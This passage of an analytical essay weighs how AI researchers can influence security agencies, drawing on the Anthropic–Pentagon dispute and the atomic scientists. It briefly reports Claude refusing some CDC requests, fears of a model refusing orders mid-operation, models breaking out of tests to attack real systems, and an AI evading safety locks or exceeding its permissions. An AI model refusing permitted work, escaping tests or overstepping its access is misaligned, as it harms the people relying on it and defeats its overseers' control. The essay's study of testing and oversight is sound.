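The Pentagon replied on 3 September that her ruling concerned a separate action under a separate law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Three weeks later the Washington appeals court sided with the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude was a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He took seriously Hegseth's warning that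 an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The worry that a model might refuse orders has some basis. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin saw no sign of malice. But the government conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so unpredictability alone doesn't explain why the government singled out Anthropic.

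The Pentagon's better argument is that Anthropic might make new demands. At the hearing in May, the Pentagon's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A commander who had built his plans around a model would be in trouble if its maker objected halfway through a war. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in their defence work, although a contractor's system could also fail if Claude refused a task.

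Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). No decision had been announced by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. Until then, the exclusion under the second law stands.

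As a supplier, Anthropic did not change the Pentagon's mind, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic may have had more effect on Congress. Within a few months, members introduced three bills that would write limits like Anthropic's into law. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower measure that would ban letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

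Anthropic lost business because it refused to sell certain things, though its public criticism was also at issue. The government's decision about Oppenheimer's clearance depended partly on its view of his advice, which is a different reason to punish someone.

### What the White House asked for in June

On 5 June, while both cases were pending, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and to buy from several companies so that they don't depend on one.

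The instructions about suppliers seem to respond to the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the new policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring read this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text doesn't quite go that far, since a contractual limit on use doesn't by itself let a company switch a system off, and Anthropic had no such ability.

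The memorandum also includes measures that safety researchers want. It tells agencies to fund research on making AI reliable and controllable, and gives officials 120 days to propose standard ways of testing it. It bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, but that doesn't resolve Anthropic's complaint that the law itself was out of date. The memorandum gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its main directive on autonomous weapons. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump was removing safeguards and offering only "lip service" to rights.

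The most interesting part for advisers is a plan for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government whom officials could call on. Crowell & Moring noted that the memorandum doesn't explain how the reserve would work, or whether companies would feel obliged to contribute staff to keep their contracts.

Contractors are also less free to talk to Congress. On 20 November Trump ordered them to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their dealings with the executive branch. If officials decide that executive privilege covers a communication, the contractor must withhold it. Employees who hope Congress will ask their company what it told the Pentagon may therefore wait a long time for an answer.

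### What officials told a survey

The people who receive this advice seem to be more worried than official policy suggests. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed American national security specialists between 30 April and 15 July for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). They sent 350 invitations and got 111 completed surveys, each with more than 70 questions. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years.

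Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 per cent, but the middle half ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. One in four gave at least a 10 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe, defined in the survey as killing at least 10 million people.

The survey also asked people how much risk of catastrophe they would accept. Of those who answered this question and also estimated the actual risk, 61 per cent put it at or above their limit. The Pentagon had taken a different view in its January strategy, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

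Nearly all respondents (96 per cent) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Far fewer supported the limits that Anthropic had fought over. A ban on lethal autonomous weapons without human authorisation had 56 per cent support, and a ban on AI in mass surveillance had 52 per cent, the lowest of any limit in the survey.

These figures can't be generalized to American officials as a whole, because the researchers recruited people through professional networks and their acquaintances, which probably attracted people already interested in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work. But the survey closed just before several companies disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and attacked real systems, so the same people might be more worried now.

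Several respondents complained that the government cannot check what AI companies tell it. One described a "dependence on industry voices" with "no independent capacity for evaluation". Without its own tests, the government has to take companies' claims "on faith rather than measurement", according to a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. This also hurts companies that give honest warnings, because officials have no good way to tell those warnings from exaggerations.

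### The cryptography findings

Officials did confirm one such warning in December. On the 5th, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discovery while testing unreleased models and told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected.

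The government had already started to act. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive American networks and spies on foreign ones, urged the operators of those American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The Record reported that month, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

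This looks like real influence. The move to new standards was already under way, but the findings led officials to speed it up. Officials didn't need a forecast to persuade them, because specialists could check the mathematics. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, acted on Anthropic's findings while the Pentagon was still excluding the company's products as a security risk.

According to Digg's December summary of a New York Times report, the NSA then asked both companies, in return, to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

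There is a good case for a pause, since each new discovery might leak before anyone can replace the broken systems. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it might benefit from knowing about weaknesses that others don't. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser replied in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but keep working, because nobody can assume the discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Two companies had just found weaknesses independently, which supports her argument.

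### Stay or leave

The employees who do such work disagree about whether they should be at these companies. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quoted in its headline a departing employee's charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives". The 10 per cent estimate came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and was still there. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that month that he considers current models low-risk.

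On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice was for employees, and it doesn't imply that they should stop advising governments. Bengio himself advises governments as chair of an international scientific report on AI safety.

Others want to change things from their current positions. Over the summer more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at the leading companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They criticised the race in public without resigning. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who runs the institute behind the survey, wrote that the companies should build the capacity to test AI "inside and outside government" instead of just racing to make it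 more powerful. Amodei defended supplying the military while keeping his two limits, and told officials that he made his proposals "with tremendous respect and deference" for their expertise.

The main argument for staying is that someone less worried would probably take the job. Employees also see new models before anyone else, and an outsider could not have warned the NSA about what an unreleased model had found. The main argument for leaving is that safety researchers make a company look responsible and help it release more powerful models, even if managers overrule them whenever it matters.

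Which side is right depends mostly on whether managers change important decisions because a safety researcher objects. Outsiders can rarely see that, but they can more easily see resignations. Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon left, but neither company is known to have changed its plans because of him. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

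The survey respondents complained most bluntly that the government lacks experts who don't work for the companies. People who leave the companies could help with this, but they would lose access to the newest models. Much of what they knew would be out of date within months unless a government could restore that access.

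## Which lessons carry over to AI researchers?

AI researchers deciding whether to work with a security agency often look to the atomic scientists for guidance. Officials make the comparison too. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). Scholars disagree about how much anyone can learn from the comparison.

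### What 43 studies did with the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web, then followed up the reference lists. She left out works that discuss the analogy without looking closely at a nuclear case or theory.

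Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. The works note many of the same differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, it changes very fast, private companies lead it, and no event has produced agreement about its dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb.

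Her main finding is that the comparison can still be useful for purposes other than copying nuclear policies. Some authors borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others look for mistakes to avoid, or cite the bold plans of 1946 to show that bold plans for AI are worth discussing. Even a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can be instructive if it is clear why it would fail.

That is a fair defence of studying the history, but it makes the comparison almost impossible to fault, since similarities and differences both count in its favour. Advice about how to behave has to meet a stricter test, because a lesson carries over only if whatever made it true of physicists is also true of AI researchers. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recommends reading the bomb's history as a traveller's account of a nearby country, useful for hints but not as a map.

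### What the critics object to

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences outweigh the similarities. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can look for a step that has no peaceful purpose. AI has no such step, since a model that helps a chemist design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero would rather copy agreements that limit behaviour, such as the US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. This is a strong objection to copying the nuclear treaties, but it has little bearing on how scientists should deal with officials.

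Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear attack, with the heads of AI companies, who decide whether to release models that could harm millions of people. Although the harm from a release would come later, when other people misused the model, she finds the comparison helpful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility.

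In *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), the historian Adam Tooze objects that comparing AI to the nuclear arms race comforts people, because in the usual story governments managed the race and the West won the Cold War. That is a good reason to distrust politicians who invoke Los Alamos, but the scientists' own record is less comforting, since they got little of what they asked for in 1945 and 1946.

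### Where the two situations differ

Private companies own the most advanced AI systems. In 2023 companies built 51 notable models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. This gives companies leverage that no Manhattan Project scientist had, because they can stop work without military approval. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argued that a company could pause work on more capable models on its own terms, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody followed. By late September 2026 OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026).

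But the owners also want to sell the product, and a pause costs them money. Employees have much less leverage than owners. Critics of the employees' open letter on slowing AI commonly replied that the signatories could just stop, according to The AI Daily Brief. That reply suits executives better than employees, whose companies could carry on without them. Ownership could also change, as senior officials have discussed having the government buy stakes in the big AI companies, Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That could give officials more control, but also a financial reason to want fast sales.

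AI researchers can change employers, whereas an American physicist who wanted to work on the bomb in 1944 had only one project to join. AI researchers therefore give up less by resigning, and their threats to resign are more believable. But resigning can defeat its purpose if the researcher joins a rival that is racing just as hard.

AI models can be copied, which mostly weakens a researcher's influence. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run it, and people can remove its safeguards with a little extra training, so one company's caution provides less protection. But published weights also let outsiders examine a powerful system without a security clearance, which physicists needed to examine a bomb.

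AI also changes within months, so an adviser's knowledge goes out of date quickly. Losing access therefore hurts an AI adviser more than it hurt Richard Garwin, who could use what he had learned on PSAC for years. But AI advisers have more decisions to influence. If they fail to affect one release, they can try to affect the next, whereas Franck's committee had only one chance and missed it.

The last difference is that an AI system may itself be the danger. The atomic scientists asked governments to give up an advantage over an enemy. A model that ignores its instructions threatens the agency using it, so the agency has its own reason to listen. However, officials may doubt that a useful model will act against them, whereas they needed little persuading that an atomic bomb would explode. The break-ins during security tests in 2026 made the warnings more concrete.

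### Early access does not bring a say over use

The physicists who had warned Roosevelt lost their influence because the government soon owned the factories and could manage without any one physicist. An AI company's employee is in much the same position because the company owns the model.

An AI company can set terms while officials depend on it. Anthropic tried to, and the government responded by excluding it and telling agencies to buy from several suppliers. The lesson therefore holds for individual researchers and increasingly applies to companies too. Someone who joins a programme hoping to influence it later should ask what officials could not do if she left.

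### Safety fixes succeed when they also serve the user

Kennedy ordered locks on nuclear weapons that gave him more control, while the armed services resisted locks on their own people. AI officials will probably divide in a similar way. Commanders want a model that follows orders reliably, so they should welcome a fix that makes it more reliable, but a fix that limits what they may order will meet resistance, as Anthropic's limits did.

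Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, has called for a "permissive action link for AI", a safety device that America would want its competitors to use too. Sharing it could be difficult. A study by Ding that Hatz reviewed found that countries needed a lot of trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, because explaining it could expose secrets. The device would also be harder to build than the lock on a nuclear bomb, because an AI system might try to get round it.

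A good safeguard can also encourage people to take more risks. In another study in the review, Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it leads competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Kennedy resumed sending weapons to Europe once the locks were on the way. A researcher who offers an agency a safeguard should therefore find out what the agency plans to do once the safeguard is in place.

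### Dissent needs a second patron

Garwin could go to Congress when Nixon ignored him, while Sakharov had no one to appeal to beyond Brezhnev. American AI researchers, like Garwin, can turn to a legislature and a free press. *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act to address the issues raised by Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon.

AI researchers can also reach the public faster than the atomic scientists could. Jacob Coxon's post announcing his resignation from Anthropic had 170 million views within days, according to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026). But his readers had no power over Anthropic comparable to the Senate's power to deny money for Nixon's missile defence. Public attention helps a dissenter mainly when it influences someone who can pass a law, cancel a contract or fire an executive.

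This lesson applies best to unclassified work. An adviser with a security clearance can share secret evidence only with people who are allowed to hear it, so she needs to know beforehand who they are.

### Secrecy protects false claims about a race

The physicists could not check how far Germany had got toward a bomb. After Hiroshima, the Manhattan Project's publicists played up the race with Germany because it made a good story and seemed to justify the project, according to the blog post *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015).

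Outsiders can check more claims about AI than they could about nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could download, as having reached frontier-level performance. A researcher who doubts that Chinese companies are close to the frontier can test their published models herself.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment warned in an essay published by the Federation of American Scientists that news of an AI breakthrough might not spread immediately. He noted that even after American aircraft had collected traces of the first Soviet atomic test, analysts disagreed about what they had found. The old lesson still applies to claims about unreleased models and secret programmes, and a researcher should ask for the evidence before helping to speed up work in response. AI companies can also profit from the belief that there is a race.

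### Officials can pick the expert they like

This lesson applies more strongly to AI than it did to the hydrogen bomb, because the heads of AI companies sell the technology they advise on. Teller and Oppenheimer had reputations at stake in 1949, but they weren't selling hydrogen bombs. Axios reported that by August 2026 the heads of AI companies were pressing rival plans on Washington and disagreeing about whether spreading powerful AI or containing it would make people safer.

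Better tests would leave officials less room to choose the answer they want. But participants in a February 2026 meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. A model that passes one agency's test may therefore fail at another agency's job.

Experts can also separate what they measured from what they recommend. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered risk analysis, believed that experts in a democracy should estimate a risk and let society's decision-makers say how much is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* uses his work to criticise AI companies for both estimating risks and deciding how much risk is acceptable. His rule would make it harder for an official to present a political choice as a technical finding. But it assumes that somebody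 sets the limit. If nobody does, an expert who reports only a number leaves the company or the agency to decide what it means.

### A panel should choose its own members and have several sponsors

JASON's rules worked because most of its members had secure university jobs and could see secret data. Many of the people who know the newest AI models work for companies that sell to the security agencies, and some own shares in those companies. If these people chose one another for an advisory panel, it would be independent of the Pentagon but not of the AI industry. Academics have fewer conflicts of interest but usually get access to the models later.

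An AI panel would therefore need rules about members' financial interests and a right to test unreleased models. Companies give the government early access voluntarily, so a company could withdraw it if it disliked the results. Several sponsors would still help, provided they did not all depend on one contract, as JASON's did.

### Is it better to be the one who decides?

Two opinion pieces from 2026 drew nearly opposite conclusions from the Manhattan Project. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Posner (2026) wrote that the project's scientists worried about the bomb but felt powerless to limit it. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concluded that scientists have "considerable influence and agency".

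Langosco (2022), in the July 2022 internet forum post *Linkpost*, summarised a case study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis of how Szilard, Bohr and others failed to control the bomb. Burja and Lerangis took a stronger version of the pessimistic view, concluding that to affect decisions reliably you "must yourself be the decision-maker", because officials can ignore prestige, access, expertise and good arguments. Langosco was sympathetic but not fully convinced, and accepted the weaker claim that influence requires understanding the institution and having a concrete idea of how to change its decisions.

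The best reply came from a commenter named Ramiro, who argued that officials regarded the physicists as experts on building the bomb but had no reason to defer to them on whether to use it. He added that scientists had done better elsewhere, for example with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, because their conclusions were closer to what governments wanted. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* supports the first point. The government approved an enormous project based largely on calculations, before anyone had produced a chain reaction, yet it spied on the people who had done those calculations.

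Ramiro's explanation fits the later record better than the strong claim does. Agnew got the locks he wanted and Eisenhower's advisers held off missile defence, although none of them had the authority to order either. In both cases, the president was already inclined to listen. The pessimists still have a point that this kind of advice does not work reliably, since it failed under other presidents.

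AI researchers can follow the pessimists' advice more literally than physicists could, by running a company. Dario Amodei runs one and can decide whether to release a model. But he also now has a commercial interest and the kind of personal power that worries Gibbons, and he still could not make the Pentagon accept his terms.

### An example: testing a model in secret

Suppose an intelligence agency wants an AI model to sort intercepted messages and send the urgent ones to analysts. It asks a university researcher to check whether the model ever exceeds its permissions, such as by opening files it has no need to see. She would get a security clearance and six weeks to do the work. She has the most bargaining power before she signs, so she should settle several things before then.

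She should begin by asking how many violations the agency would accept, because officials who set the limit after seeing her results can choose one that the model has already met. The limit also determines how many tests she needs. Say she runs 300 tests and finds no violations. A model that breaks the rules once in every 100 tasks would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty, and if the agency gave it 5,000 tasks a day, it would commit about 50 violations daily. To have the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 tests without a violation. Even 30,000 would be enough only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work.

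She also needs to know what she is approving. The Federation of American Scientists suggests testing an AI system together with the people who use it, and requiring a new review before a tool is used for a riskier task. Her report should cover one version of the model, with specified permissions, used only to sort messages. If the agency updates the model or lets it choose surveillance targets, her approval should lapse.

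The office that hired her probably wants the model to pass. She should ask for her full report to go to a named official outside the project, since Roy Woodruff wrote corrections that his director declined to send. She should also get in writing which inspector general and congressional committees she may approach if that official ignores her.

She and the agency could also agree on a short unclassified statement of whether she recommended using the model, and on a date for making it public. Otherwise an official could tell Congress that an independent expert had examined the system and let everyone assume she approved. She should also find out which of her future papers the agency can review and how long each review may take, or she could lose the right to publish work she would have done anyway.

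An adviser's fee should be the same whatever she concludes, and she should keep her university job. Either side should be able to end the contract without a finding against her, as Oppenheimer's lawyer unsuccessfully proposed. Rotblat had to keep his reasons for leaving to himself, so she might ask permission to say that she left over a disagreement about testing, without giving details.

The agency is unlikely to agree to all of this. The written limit and the reader outside the project matter most, because without them officials can redefine success or suppress the report. If the agency refuses both, her main contribution may be letting it say it consulted an expert, and she would probably do more good testing published models in the open.
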